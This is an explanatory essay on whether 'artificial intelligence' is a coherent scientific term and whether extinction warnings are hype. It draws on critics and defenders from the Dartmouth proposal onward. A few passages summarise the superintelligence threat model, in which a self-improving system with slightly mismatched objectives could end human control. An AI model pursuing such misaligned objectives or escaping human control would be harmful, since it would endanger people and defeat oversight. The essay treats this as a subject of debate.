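# Whether "artificial intelligence" is a scientific term, and whether warnings about AI are hype

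## Two criticisms and where the term came from

"Artificial intelligence" (AI) refers to a research field that began in the 1950s, to that field's long-run goal, and to a changing set of products, currently mostly chatbots and the systems companies build on them. Some computer scientists and linguists think the term does not refer to anything science or engineering can use. Many of these critics, and others who accept the term, also think warnings of machines wiping out humanity are hype, meaning claims that go beyond the evidence.

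Eric Siegel's *A.I. Is a Big Fat Lie* (2019) makes both criticisms bluntly. Siegel founded the conference series Predictive Analytics World and used to teach Columbia University's graduate course in AI. He adapted the article from an episode of his comic web show, which explains the tone.

Siegel makes three claims. The first is that machine learning, the set of methods that fit a program's behaviour to data, is real and valuable but limited to a small part of what people can do, because nearly all its successes depend on large sets of examples labelled with the right answer. The second is that "AI" is a brand with no definition. He says the term "has no place in science or engineering", though he is happy to leave it to philosophers and science-fiction writers. The third is that the robot apocalypse is "a ghost story". He expects computer errors to kill people, in self-driving cars and in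 hospitals, but not on a catastrophic scale unless human attackers intend it, because operators can take a faulty system offline and fix it.

### The Dartmouth proposal

The term dates from August 1955, when John McCarthy of Dartmouth College, Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories asked for money to hold a summer workshop. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* described a "2 month, 10 man study" based on the conjecture that researchers can, in principle, describe learning and every other part of intelligence exactly enough for a machine to simulate it. The four thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of the problems they planned to study in a single summer.

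The proposal lists seven of these problems, and they are a mixed lot:

- writing programs that take full advantage of existing computers
- programming a computer to use language
- arranging networks of simulated neurons so that they form concepts
- measuring how much calculation a problem requires
- self-improvement by machines
- forming abstractions from sensory and other data
- the part that randomness plays in creative thinking

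Researchers had already published work on some of these. On others, the four had little more than a hunch, and they admitted it. For instance, they speculated that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules, but added that nobody had formulated the idea very precisely or worked out examples.

The linguist Emily Bender argues in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the name was a marketing term even here. In her account, the proposers needed a name that would tie unlike problems together, appeal to a funder and distance the proposers from a neighbouring group. Calling their premise a conjecture also spared them from supporting it or defining "learning" and "intelligence". The historian of computing Thomas Haigh gives a similar account in *Conjoined Twins* (2023), published in Communications of the ACM. He writes that AI began as a brand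 that researchers at a few elite institutions used to link their work to lofty goals and win support for it.

The neighbouring field was cybernetics, which Norbert Wiener had named in 1948 as a science of communication and control in animals and machines. Its stock example is the thermostat, which holds a room at a set temperature without any concept of hot or cold. McCarthy (1988), in *Review of The Question of Artificial Intelligence by Bloomfield*, recalled that one reason for inventing the term "artificial intelligence" was to escape association with cybernetics. He thought the field's concentration on analog feedback was misguided, and he wanted to avoid having to either accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. The philosopher David Gunkel, who quotes the remark, concludes that the name was as much a political decision as a scientific one, and he suggests going back to "cybernetics".

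So it is historically fair to say that the term began as branding. That counts less against the term than it seems to, because in Haigh's account the neighbouring fields started in much the same way. "Cybernetics" was its promoters' second attempt at a brand, after they failed to get a "Teleological Society" going. The first computer science departments combined compilers, numerical analysis and machine architecture because these had all grown up around the same new machines, and few people conclude from this that computer science is not a subject. Nor is it odd for a research programme to start from a premise that nobody has yet proved.

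The founders did narrow what counted as machine thought. In 1949 Edmund Berkeley, who wrote the first popular book on computers, called any device a mechanical brain if it handled information and flexibly controlled the order of its own operations, a definition that included a home-made kit with two light bulbs. The Dartmouth group kept the word "intelligence" for activities that were hard to program, such as learning and using language. Haigh describes this as a retreat from the more radical idea that every computer was already thinking.

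### Promises and cuts

The new field depended on a handful of sponsors, most of them military, and kept them interested with large promises. Herbert Simon, one of its founders, predicted in 1960 that machines would be technically able to replace people in every function of an organization in much less than 25 years. The first big cut came in machine translation, where American funding dried up after a 1966 review. ALPAC, a committee sponsored by the US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA, reported in *Language and Machines* (1966) that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect" (quoted in *Science* by Nelson, 1967).

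In 1973, the eminent applied mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council in *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey*, which he described as a lay person's view after two months with the literature. He supported research on industrial automation and on the workings of the brain, but opposed the ambitious work meant to unite the two in a science of machine intelligence. According to Haigh's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), the Council wanted the report to justify withdrawing money from a single laboratory, Donald Michie's in Edinburgh.

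Popular histories treat the years from 1974 to 1980 as the first "AI winter", a period of lost faith and funding. Haigh disputes this. The main American society for AI researchers had 1,241 members when the Lighthill report came out and 3,500 by mid-1978, and it was growing faster than computing as a whole. But membership is a better measure of interest than of grants, and Haigh accepts that the best-known laboratories may well have suffered.

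He has no such doubts about the slump of the late 1980s, which he covers in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024). Companies had been buying expert systems, programs that apply rules engineers write down after interviewing specialists. The most famous, XCON, turned customers' orders for computers into manufacturing configurations, and its first release had 480 rules. Its owner, Digital Equipment Corporation, boasted that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. But by 1989 the company had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, which few other firms could afford. Drew McDermott of Yale had described the possibility of such a collapse at a conference in 1984, including a worst case in which everybody would hurriedly rename their research projects. He noted that some colleagues already called the prospect the "AI Winter", after the nuclear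 winter that scientists were then debating.

Some of the most important work did go on under other names. AI's leaders had defined the field around symbols and logical rules, so researchers on neural networks called their work "machine learning" or "pattern recognition". When their methods took off in the 2010s, people began calling them AI. *On AI vs/as cybernetics* quotes Michael Jordan, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, pointing out the irony that Wiener's agenda of statistics, pattern recognition and control now dominates under McCarthy's label.

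Over seventy years, use of the term has tracked funding and fashion at least as closely as any technique, which supports the first criticism. The same history gives some reason to discount confident forecasts of powerful machines, including the frightening ones. But it cannot show that current methods will stall as the old ones did, because the methods are different.

### The terms in use now

Most current systems are neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical formula, arranged in layers, with many adjustable numbers. Training means changing those numbers until the outputs improve, and kinds of training differ mainly in where the measure of improvement comes from.

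Supervised learning depends on labels. Siegel gives the example of training a network to recognize objects in photographs. People first mark the trucks in a large collection of pictures. The network guesses where the trucks are, and a training program compares the guesses with the marks and adjusts the network's numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, a network that used to find 90% of the trucks may find 95%. Without the labels, the program could not determine whether an adjustment was an improvement. Siegel's technical case against dangerous machines rests on this dependence on labels.

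Self-supervised learning takes the answers from the data. Given the opening of a sentence from a book or a web page, the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that does come next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7 and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6, so confident mistakes incur large penalties. Because nobody has to label the text, the training data can include a large share of everything people have put online.

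A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train in this way and then train further, using example answers, human ratings and tasks with results a program can check, until it answers questions and follows instructions. To turn an LLM into an agent, developers run it in a loop with tools. The model receives a goal and writes a command, such as a web search or a piece of code. Ordinary software runs the command and returns the result to the model, which writes its next command. The loop continues until the model stops or someone stops it. Unlike a chatbot, which only produces text for a person to read, an agent acts on other computers.

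Two further terms describe systems that may or may not be built. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though researchers dispute the exact definition. Superintelligence means a system that far exceeds people in nearly every intellectual field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the word with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Siegel thinks the idea is ludicrous, but he summarizes the worry accurately enough: a machine competent enough to improve itself would do so repeatedly, at computer speed, until a slight mismatch between its objectives and ours could wipe us out. In this report, an extinction warning is a claim that advanced AI has a serious chance of killing all people or permanently ending human control.

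### Why the criticisms are independent

Siegel moves from his complaint about the word to his dismissal of the danger as if they were one argument, but neither follows from the other. Botanists have no scientific category of "weed", but farmers still lose crops to weeds. Even if "AI" is a hopeless term, the systems sold under it would be just as safe or dangerous if they were called "applied statistics", the name the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang prefers. Conversely, a good technical term may refer to something harmless. Siegel links the two with a third claim, that intelligence is not a single scale which machines are climbing towards us and past us. He uses this claim against both the word and the danger, and each use needs its own evidence.

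People hold all four combinations. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality who has worked at Microsoft since 2006, dislikes the term but takes the danger seriously. Yann LeCun, who built up Meta's AI research laboratory, accepts the term and rejects the warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies the current systems, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, accept both.

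| | Warnings of extinction are overblown | Extinction is a real possibility |
|---|---|---|
| **Rejects the term "AI"** | Siegel, Bender | Lanier |
| **Accepts the term "AI"** | LeCun | Hinton, Russell |

Siegel's position is clear from the phrases already quoted. Bender writes that the term does not refer to a coherent set of technologies and never has. She and the sociologist Alex Hanna made the second criticism in *Scientific American* in 2023, arguing that talk of the end of humanity is hype and that the harms worth attention are those already happening.

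Lanier is the hardest to place. He told UnHerd that the term is "very wiggly", and in the *New Yorker* he called it misleading and perhaps a little dangerous. He also told UnHerd that he is "not anti-doomist" and that "we could confuse ourselves into extinction with our own code". He thinks this could happen through human folly, because people who mistake software for an alien mind lower their own standards to make it look clever, and then stop explaining and controlling it. He compares this to the Boeing 737 Max, whose crashes he blames less on the flight-correction software than on how the company sold it, withheld information about it and trained pilots for it. Lanier refused to sign the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development because he thought it mystified the technology. He belongs in the right-hand column for the outcome he fears, but he rejects the usual account of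 how it would happen and puts no probability on it.

LeCun has worked under the label "AI" for much of his career, but he objects to the phrase "artificial general intelligence" because, he argues, human intelligence is itself specialized. When the *Wall Street Journal* asked him in 2024 whether AI would soon threaten humanity, he called the idea "complete B.S."

Russell co-wrote the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. He and Hinton signed the one-sentence statement of May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

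## The case that the term has no scientific meaning

People who reject the term "artificial intelligence" give at least six different reasons, which don't all support the same conclusion. Some would show that the term is vague, like "tall", which has no exact height at which it starts to apply. Others would show that it is misleading, like "koala bear", since koalas are marsupials, though everyone knows which animal the speaker means. The most radical conclusion is that the term refers to nothing, like "phlogiston", the substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed left a material when it burned. Scientists would have to abandon a term that refers to nothing, but a vague or misleading one may only need revision.

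### Definitions

Siegel says that most definitions of AI amount to "smart computer", and that some repeat the word they are supposed to explain, as in "intelligence demonstrated by a machine". He sorts the rest into three groups.

One group of definitions describes AI as getting a computer to think like a human. Siegel objects that we have very little insight into how brains work. He thinks it is unrealistic to copy a brain neuron by neuron, and that introspection tells us little about the processes that produce our thoughts.

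Another group of definitions describes AI as getting a computer to act like a human. Siegel says computers can't do this because people are too complex to understand themselves fully, let alone write themselves down as code. He also dismisses the best-known test of human-like behaviour, Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. He argues that fooling the judge is an arbitrary accomplishment, and that the standard changes as people learn to spot the tricks.

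The last family defines AI as getting computers to solve problems that seem to require intelligence, such as driving, recognizing faces or playing chess. The problem is that once a computer can do the task, people see that the procedure is mechanical and stop finding it impressive. Siegel cites the computer scientist Larry Tesler's suggestion that intelligence is "whatever machines haven't done yet", a definition that no machine could ever meet.

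Siegel's account of Watson, the IBM computer that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy* in 2011, illustrates the problem. He calls Watson's performance the most intelligent-seeming thing he has ever seen a computer do, then explains how it worked. IBM gave Watson 25,000 old questions with their answers, and the program treated each new question as a long series of yes-or-no predictions (is it Abraham Lincoln? is it George Washington?) until one came out as a confident yes. Watson is still useful after that explanation, but it seems much less clever.

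Siegel's objections to the first two families are weaker than they look, because they mostly concern whether anyone can build AI. A term can have a clear definition even if nobody can ever build what it describes, as with "perpetual-motion machine". He was also too confident about what couldn't be built. In 2019 he thought there was no hope of talking computers because there was no labelled data for "talking like a person", but LLMs have since learned to converse mostly from unlabelled text. His objection to the third family does concern the definition itself, though researchers could avoid the problem by writing down the list of tasks in advance and sticking to it.

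Siegel also doesn't discuss defining AI as rational action, so his sorting is incomplete. *That's AI?* (Sweeney, 2003) recounts that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig surveyed eight textbooks of the time and sorted their definitions of AI into four groups. Two concern thinking or acting like a human, as Siegel's do. The other two concern thinking or acting rationally. Russell and Norvig's own textbook adopts the last of these, under which an AI system chooses the actions expected to serve its objectives best, whether or not a person would choose them.

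Bender raises a harder problem by asking whether a system counts as AI if it can do something that previously only people could do, or only if it can do anything people can do. A pocket calculator meets the first standard, and no existing system meets the second. People draw the line at different places between the two. This shows that the term is vague, but not that nothing qualifies as AI.

### One word for many machines

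Bender also argues that the term "AI" groups together "diverse and unrelated technologies". Her examples include programs that predict the shape of a protein, programs that play chess or Go, machine translation, automatic transcription, recommendation systems, programs that match photographs of the same person, and LLMs. In her view, grouping them suggests that a single technology folds proteins, plays chess, translates and chats, which creates the illusion of something that can learn flexibly. She writes that they are separate, purpose-built systems, even if some use similar components.

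Bender's concession about components matters more than she allows. Her examples span seven decades, and include transcription work from 1952, three years before the Dartmouth proposal, and translation work from 1993. Engineers built those older systems in very different ways. Modern ones have much more in common, because developers now use neural networks for translation, transcription, face matching and protein prediction. "Purpose-built" is also an odd description of an LLM, which can translate a letter, summarize a contract and write a program. But Bender is right that a buyer can't judge from an LLM's fluency how well a different program predicts protein shapes or picks out a face in a crowd.

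She also grants that AI names a research field, with conferences going back to 1969, and that the field aims partly to find methods that work across many tasks. So by her own account the term refers to something, but she argues that it doesn't refer to a coherent set of technologies.

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, split this complaint into three:

- **Conceptual indeterminacy:** nobody has found conditions that everyone accepts for calling something AI.
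- **Referential indeterminacy:** speakers use the term for things of different kinds (a method, a model, an application, a research programme, the infrastructure, a speculative future machine) and slide between them without saying so.
- **Ontological indeterminacy:** the things have no common nature, and history, institutions and commerce partly impose their shared identity.

None of these implies the others. For example, gold was a single substance long before chemists could say what made it gold, so a category with uncertain criteria isn't necessarily artificial.

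Using "AI" to mean different things can seriously weaken an argument. Luccioni and LaCroix give the example of Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who said in 2026 that the world would use a lot more fossil fuel in four or five years' time, but that anyone who wants a sustainable future should "lean into AI". They answer that the programs most useful for climate modelling, materials science and monitoring biodiversity are mostly orders of magnitude smaller than the LLMs for which companies are building new data centres. Huang's argument weighs the benefits of the small programs against the electricity used by the large ones, and it sounds plausible only because both are called AI.

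Still, a term with too many referents is different from a term with none. The United States has many towns called Springfield, so "Springfield has a good hospital" is ambiguous, but nobody would conclude that Springfield doesn't exist. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, explicitly deny that "artificial intelligence" fails to refer in the way that "the present King of France" does. They are concerned about the gap between the everyday meaning of "intelligence" and the systems people describe with it. That gap makes the term misleading, which is a serious fault, but it doesn't mean the term refers to nothing.

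### McDermott's renaming test

The AI researcher Drew McDermott complained in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976) that his colleagues were fooling themselves with names he called "wishful mnemonics". For example, a researcher might call the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND. In a passage that the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, McDermott says that this researcher is assuming what the program is supposed to show, and may mislead a lot of people, most of all himself. He suggests calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believes that it carries out some part of understanding.

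The test works because a computer makes no use of what a label means in English. Many programs of the period stored knowledge as links between labelled points, such as

IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND)

which an English reader takes as a fact about happiness. In an example that Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You* quotes, McDermott renames STATE-OF-MIND as G1073. The line becomes

IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073)

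and looks much more dubious. Yet as long as the programmer changes the label everywhere, the program runs exactly as before. If HAPPINESS gets an arbitrary label too, the line records only that one symbol stands in some relation to another. The reader supplied everything else.

McDermott also objected to the name of a whole program, the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote in the late 1950s. By 1976 he considered it a particularly stupid program for solving puzzles. C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver* records his view that it should have been called LFGNS, for "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher", which would have spared everybody a lot of needless excitement.

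He was criticizing the names given to programs and their parts. Dr. Dobb's, a programmers' magazine, summarized the mistake as naming an identifier after what you want the program to do instead of what it does. He worked in the field himself, and he ended by saying that most AI workers were responsible people who produced good work despite the field's pitfalls. His test is easy to extend to the phrase "artificial intelligence", since "intelligence", like UNDERSTAND, names an ability that researchers hope to produce, but doing so goes further than he did.

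A program can also pass McDermott's test, because he considers the offender guilty only "until proven innocent". If a program called G0034 can answer questions about a text that its developers have never seen, its name can't have produced the answers. So the argument shows that a name is no evidence of an ability, and critics still have to examine each program to see whether it has that ability.

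Wishful names are now less common inside the programs, because a neural network consists of unnamed numbers, but they appear instead in settings and advertising. LaCroix and colleagues cite a setting called `enable_Thinking`, which makes a language model write more intermediate text before its answer. McDermott would presumably have preferred a meaningless name, such as `enable_G0034`.

### Parnas and the penny-matcher

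David Parnas, one of the founders of software engineering, thinks the term excuses bad work. As a student at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, he learned about AI from some of the field's founders. His science and engineering classes stressed definitions based on measurement, but the AI lectures used vague concepts that nobody could measure. More than fifty years later, he wrote in *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Parnas, 2017) that he had yet to hear a scientific definition of the term.

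Parnas mainly objects to heuristic programs, which follow rules of thumb drawn from experience and unsupported by theory. An early Carnegie thesis defined such a program as one that "does not always get the right answer". People can use rules of thumb safely, he argues, because most people will ignore a rule that tells them to do something stupid, whereas a computer will follow it. He accepts heuristics when several answers are acceptable and the heuristic only selects among them or puts them in order, or when it speeds up a search that will either find a solution or show that none exists. He considers heuristic programming untrustworthy anywhere else.

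His best illustration is a small box that a graduate student, Robert Dupchak, built around 1964. The box played penny matching, in which two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. A player who decides by tossing a fair coin will win half the rounds in the long run, whatever the opponent does. But people who choose in their heads tend to fall into patterns, which the box exploited. It stored its opponent's past moves and played as if the patterns would repeat. For example, if the box won on a match and its opponent had usually followed two heads with a tail, it would play tails after the opponent's next two heads.

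The box beat the students consistently, and they concluded that it must be very intelligent. But anyone who knew what was inside could beat it by working out which move the pattern predicted and playing the other one. "It was Dupchak who was intelligent", Parnas writes. He thinks depending on such software for anything serious would be dangerous, because a good record against unsuspecting opponents doesn't show what will happen when someone departs from the pattern.

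Parnas tells a similar story about a 1967 thesis he examined. The student had written a program that supposedly understood both drawings and typed questions about them, such as whether there was a triangle inside a rectangle. The program appeared to work when the student demonstrated it, but when Parnas tried it himself, he repeatedly found inputs that made it fail. Herbert Simon, who had supervised the work, replied that it "was not designed for antagonistic users".

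These are good arguments against trusting a program because of a demonstration. They have less to do with the word, since Dupchak's box would have been just as easy to beat if the students had called it a pattern recorder. According to Parnas, the word adds concealment. A seller who says "AI" hasn't told the buyer how the product works, and Parnas admits that the mechanism behind the label is sometimes sound. In a talk the next year, Parnas (2018), in *My Concerns About Artificial Intelligence*, listed five things the term can mean:

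- automation, when the speaker is arguing that AI is useful
- a program that appears intelligent
- a program that mimics human ways of thinking
- a program that uses heuristics
- a lazy way to solve a problem without analysing it

He advises asking which one the speaker means. This is good advice only when a term has several meanings rather than none.

Parnas sometimes insists on a definition when the task doesn't require one. A reader of his 2017 article, Uri Kartoun, proposed that scientists develop an equation for estimating the risk from AI. In his reply, printed in *Toward an Equation that Anticipates AI Risks*, Parnas said that without a definition of AI, no formula can reliably predict the risk of using it. That may well be true of AI in general, but an engineer can measure how often a particular program misreads a particular kind of scan without first defining intelligence.

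His preference for conventional mathematics over neural networks has not held up well either. He wrote in 2017 that conventional programs are generally more efficient, and that character recognition remained unsolved. Siegel, who dislikes the term just as much, credits neural networks with awe-inspiring results in object recognition and a much-improved Google Translate. Nobody can specify exactly what counts as a correct answer in tasks like these, so no program can be proven correct.

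Parnas prefers to change the task. He describes a laboratory that tried to build a robot to fetch tools for assembly-line workers, who tossed the tools into a box after use. The robot couldn't find the right tool in the heap. Eventually the workers handed each tool to the robot, which put it in the box and recorded its location. This works in a factory, but it is hard to see an equivalent for translating a novel.

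### Engineering and collaboration

Berkeley researcher Michael Jordan thinks the term misrepresents the purpose of the work. In his 2018 essay *Artificial Intelligence: The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*, he writes that most of what people now call AI is machine learning, which grew out of statistics and computer science. Companies had long used it to detect fraud and recommend products, and nobody doing this was trying to imitate a person. Jordan compares the present to the time before civil engineering, when people built bridges and some of them fell down. He thinks society needs a similar engineering discipline for large systems that draw conclusions from data, and that talk of imitating human intelligence distracts from creating one.

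Jordan's example is a scan during his wife's pregnancy. A geneticist saw white spots around the heart of the fetus and said that they raised the risk of Down syndrome to 1 in 20. Jordan traced the figure to a British study from a decade earlier, and noticed that the new scanner had a higher resolution than the study's. He concluded that the spots were probably noise. A system that tracked where the numbers came from and whether they still applied would have prevented the error, while a more intelligent scanner would not have.

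Jaron Lanier objects instead to the idea that the machine is a new creature. In *Oy, AI*, an essay for Tablet, he wrote that "there is no AI". He developed the idea in The New Yorker's *There Is No A.I.* in April 2023, where he described the technology as an innovative form of social collaboration. A passage reprinted in *Think of AI as a tool* compares GPT-4, OpenAI's main model at the time, to a version of Wikipedia with much more data, mashed together using statistics.

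Lanier thinks his description has practical advantages that would be lost if we treated the output as coming from an alien mind. He told UnHerd that when a chatbot gets weird with someone, the useful explanation is that it was parodying a soap opera or some fan fiction. Developers could also trace outputs to the people whose work shaped them, and pay those whose contributions were especially important.

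The comparison with Wikipedia suits a model that has learned only from human writing, but not AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program from Google's DeepMind laboratory that learned Go by playing against itself, without any records of human games. The comparison also covers less of what LLMs have learned as developers train them on more tasks with results that a program can check.

Lanier claims less than his titles suggest. He calls his argument pragmatic, and told UnHerd that the collaboration view is "equally valid, but actionable". If so, the usual view isn't false, and the reason to drop it is that people make worse decisions when they believe it. Jordan's argument is also about misdirected effort. Both men accept that the systems are real, but think most people describe them badly.

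### Who benefits from the ambiguity

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni explain why such troublesome vocabulary survives. Most common words are polysemous, which means they have several related senses, and this is usually harmless. LaCroix and colleagues call polysemy strategic when speakers gain from the ambiguity. They coin the word "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight", for one form of strategic polysemy, in which a researcher or company gives a familiar word a narrow technical definition and then uses it in public, where listeners take it in the familiar sense. If someone objects, the speaker can retreat to the technical definition.

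"Agent" is one of their examples. In everyday life, an agent has goals, deliberates and can be responsible for what happens. In computing, it can mean little more than a program that maps inputs to outputs, perhaps in a loop. Google's description of AI agents mentions reasoning, planning, memory and a level of autonomy, which sounds like the everyday meaning. A developer challenged on this can say that the word is only a technical term. LaCroix and colleagues accept that "agent" has a long and legitimate history in computer science, and object only to switching between the two meanings.

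They make the same complaint about "reasoning". "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" popularized the technique of having a model write out intermediate steps before its answer. Despite its title, the paper leaves open whether the network is actually reasoning.

LaCroix and colleagues count ambiguity as strategic if its effects are foreseeable and institutions reward it, even when each speaker is sincere. This is fair to the many researchers who mean what they say, but it makes the claim harder to test, because evidence of good faith doesn't refute it. Testing it requires evidence of how audiences interpret the terms. If people understand "agent" in the technical sense, or ignore the word and look at what the product does, the ambiguity gains the speaker very little. The paper is a philosophical analysis built on well-chosen examples, and it doesn't measure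 what listeners infer.

In *The Language Labyrinth*, Rehak (2021) argues that words like "learning" and "recognition" do no harm among AI specialists. Physicists and economists likewise give "work" different meanings, and this causes no trouble within either discipline. The problems start when a technical term returns to ordinary language and public debate. There it loses its restricted technical meaning, and officials may conclude that a system "understands" the benefit claims it processes. Rehak points out that engineers could speak of configuring a network instead of training it, and few people would expect a well-configured program to have insight into their case.

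This argument is in some tension with the claim that "AI" is meaningless, because glosslighting requires a technical meaning to fall back on. "Agent" and "reasoning" have one, and according to Siegel "AI" does too, since people often use it as a synonym for machine learning. If a company advertises artificial intelligence and, when pressed, says it only meant machine learning, it has misled its customers but has also told them what the term refers to.

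## The case for keeping the term

Critics mostly show that "artificial intelligence" is vague and often misleading. A defender can accept both points and still want to keep the term, because scientists use many other terms with the same faults. Dahlgren, in *AI is not AI is not AI*, points out that atoms aren't indivisible and that Hubble's constant isn't constant. But those misnomers are harmless because nobody now expects atoms to be indivisible. Many people who hear "intelligence" do expect intelligence, so the comparison supports using the term among specialists more than it supports using it in advertising.

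### Vague terms in other sciences

Biologists have never agreed on a definition of life. NASA's working definition is a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution, which is hard to apply to mules because they are almost always sterile. Biologists also disagree about whether viruses are alive.

"Species" has no single definition either. In Ernst Mayr's well-known definition, a species is a group of populations whose members can breed with each other but not with outsiders. That doesn't work for bacteria, which reproduce by dividing, or for fossils, so biologists use other definitions for those, based on ancestry or physical form.

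Astronomers settled on a definition of "planet" only in 2006, by a vote of the International Astronomical Union. Under that definition, a planet in our solar system must orbit the Sun, be massive enough for gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit, which Pluto has not done.

A scientific term doesn't need an exact definition that everyone accepts. But "AI" differs from all three examples. All known organisms descend from a common ancestor and share most of their basic chemistry, so biologists can study life as one thing without defining it. A chess program and an expert system for configuring computers may have nothing in common except that they run on computers. Companies advertising AI also rarely say which definition they are using, as biologists can when they use the word "species".

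Astronomers reclassified Pluto by adopting explicit criteria for planets, but AI systems tend to lose the label "AI" once they succeed, as Tesler's remark implies. The physicist Scott Hawley gives speech recognition as an example in *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) and calls the term a "moving target".

He also suggests that the label depends less on what an algorithm is than on what people intend to do with it. Scientists have fitted curves to data for centuries without calling it AI, but the same mathematics is now at the core of AI products. This makes "AI" more like "medicine" than like "life". Aspirin and insulin have little in common chemically, but both are called medicines because people use them to treat illness. Pharmacology is still a science, though knowing that something is a medicine doesn't tell a doctor how it works.

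### Clusters and replacements

Philosophers call a term a cluster concept if it comes with a list of typical features, none of them essential, and applies to anything that has enough of them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer criteria for AI that work in roughly this way. Bender quotes them:

- whether a person would need creative effort or training to do the task
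- whether the system's behaviour emerged indirectly, for instance through learning or search, or its developer specified it directly in code
- whether the system makes decisions more or less autonomously and adapts to its environment

A pocket calculator meets only the first criterion, while an LLM agent meets all of them. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue falls in between because it searched for its moves and chose them without help but couldn't adapt to anything outside chess. The criteria give a reasonable answer to Bender's question about where to draw the line between calculators and people, though they leave some cases undecided, as any cluster concept does.

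Bender also reports an objection from Ali Alkhatib, who thinks technical criteria miss the point and defines AI as an ideological project that shifts authority from individuals to centralized power. That may describe how some institutions use AI systems, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether Deep Blue was an AI system.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap recommended explication, which means replacing a vague word with a sharper term for a particular purpose, rather than asking what the word really means. The new term should stay fairly close to the old usage, have exact rules, help state general laws, and be as simple as the other requirements allow. It doesn't have to agree with the old word in every case. For example, physicists replaced "warm" with temperature, even though a metal railing feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature.

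Russell and Norvig's definition of AI in terms of rational action is an explication in this sense. It lets researchers prove which choices best serve a stated objective, though it arguably also counts a thermostat as AI. But explication is an awkward defence of the original word, because the more precise concept can replace it, as temperature replaced "warm" in physics.

### Turing and McCarthy

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing had already tried to replace the question "Can machines think?" with the imitation game. As Bender recounts, he rejected the question because answering it would require defining both "machine" and "think". In the game's original form, the judge first questions a man and a woman, one of whom tries to mislead the judge about which is which. A machine then takes the deceiver's place, and Turing asks whether the judge will be wrong as often as before.

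An experiment can answer that question without settling what thinking is. Turing didn't offer the game as a definition of thinking, since he accepted that a machine might think so differently from us that it would lose. He also predicted, too optimistically, that by the end of the twentieth century usage would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

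Bender allows that in 1950 open-ended conversation would have seemed a very good sign of thought. She says the weakness of Turing's test was apparent by 1966, when Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a chatbot that used simple rules to turn "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?" A machine can do well on the test by simulating conversation, which may take a much simpler process than the one Turing had in mind. This is a good objection to his choice of test, but not to replacing a vague question with one that can be answered by experiment. Researchers make the same kind of replacement whenever they report a score on a set of tasks.

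McCarthy disliked tying intelligence to the imitation of humans. He gave his mature view in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, a page of questions and answers he last revised in 2007. He described the field as the science and engineering of making intelligent machines, and intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. He wrote that people, many animals and some machines have it in different kinds and degrees.

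McCarthy said there was not yet a solid definition of intelligence that doesn't refer to human intelligence, because nobody could say in general which computational procedures should be called intelligent. Researchers understood some of the mechanisms of intelligence but not others, so a program might have the mechanisms for one task and lack those needed for another. He therefore rejected the yes-or-no question of whether a machine is intelligent.

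This is probably the best reply to the complaint about definitions. Scientists often define a subject properly only after studying it for a long time, and McCarthy's account doesn't rely on the single scale of intelligence that Siegel attacks. But the reply depends on the mechanisms having something in common for researchers to discover. If they don't, researchers may never find a definition.

### Established usage

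In *It's OK to call it Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the software developer Simon Willison defends the term on practical grounds. He argues that people need an agreed name for this technology to discuss it, and that "AI" is good enough and already widely understood. Academics have used it since the 1950s. McCarthy used it in the name of the laboratory he founded at Stanford in 1963, and the field has had a journal called *Artificial Intelligence* since 1970.

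Willison had spent the previous year writing "LLM" instead of "AI", and found that he had to explain it at the start of every article. The term was also becoming less accurate as developers built models that handled images as well as text. He asked people to stop interrupting discussions of AI to object to the name, because the objections displaced more productive conversations about the systems and their faults. If someone took "AI" to mean a science-fiction robot, he suggested replying that ChatGPT isn't AGI, though he admitted that "AGI" is infuriatingly hard to define too.

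Willison's post records several objections. Jim Gardner points out that the term means one thing to researchers and another to people who know only ChatGPT. Glyph Lefkowitz says many marketers and executives use the label because of this confusion, since investors associate it with godlike machines and expect enormous profits. Lefkowitz adds that much of the deception is unintentional, because a company in a sector that everyone calls AI would struggle to sell itself as anything else. Willison worries about people who mistake LLMs for the reliable machines of fiction and let them make important decisions, but he doubts that avoiding the term would prevent it.

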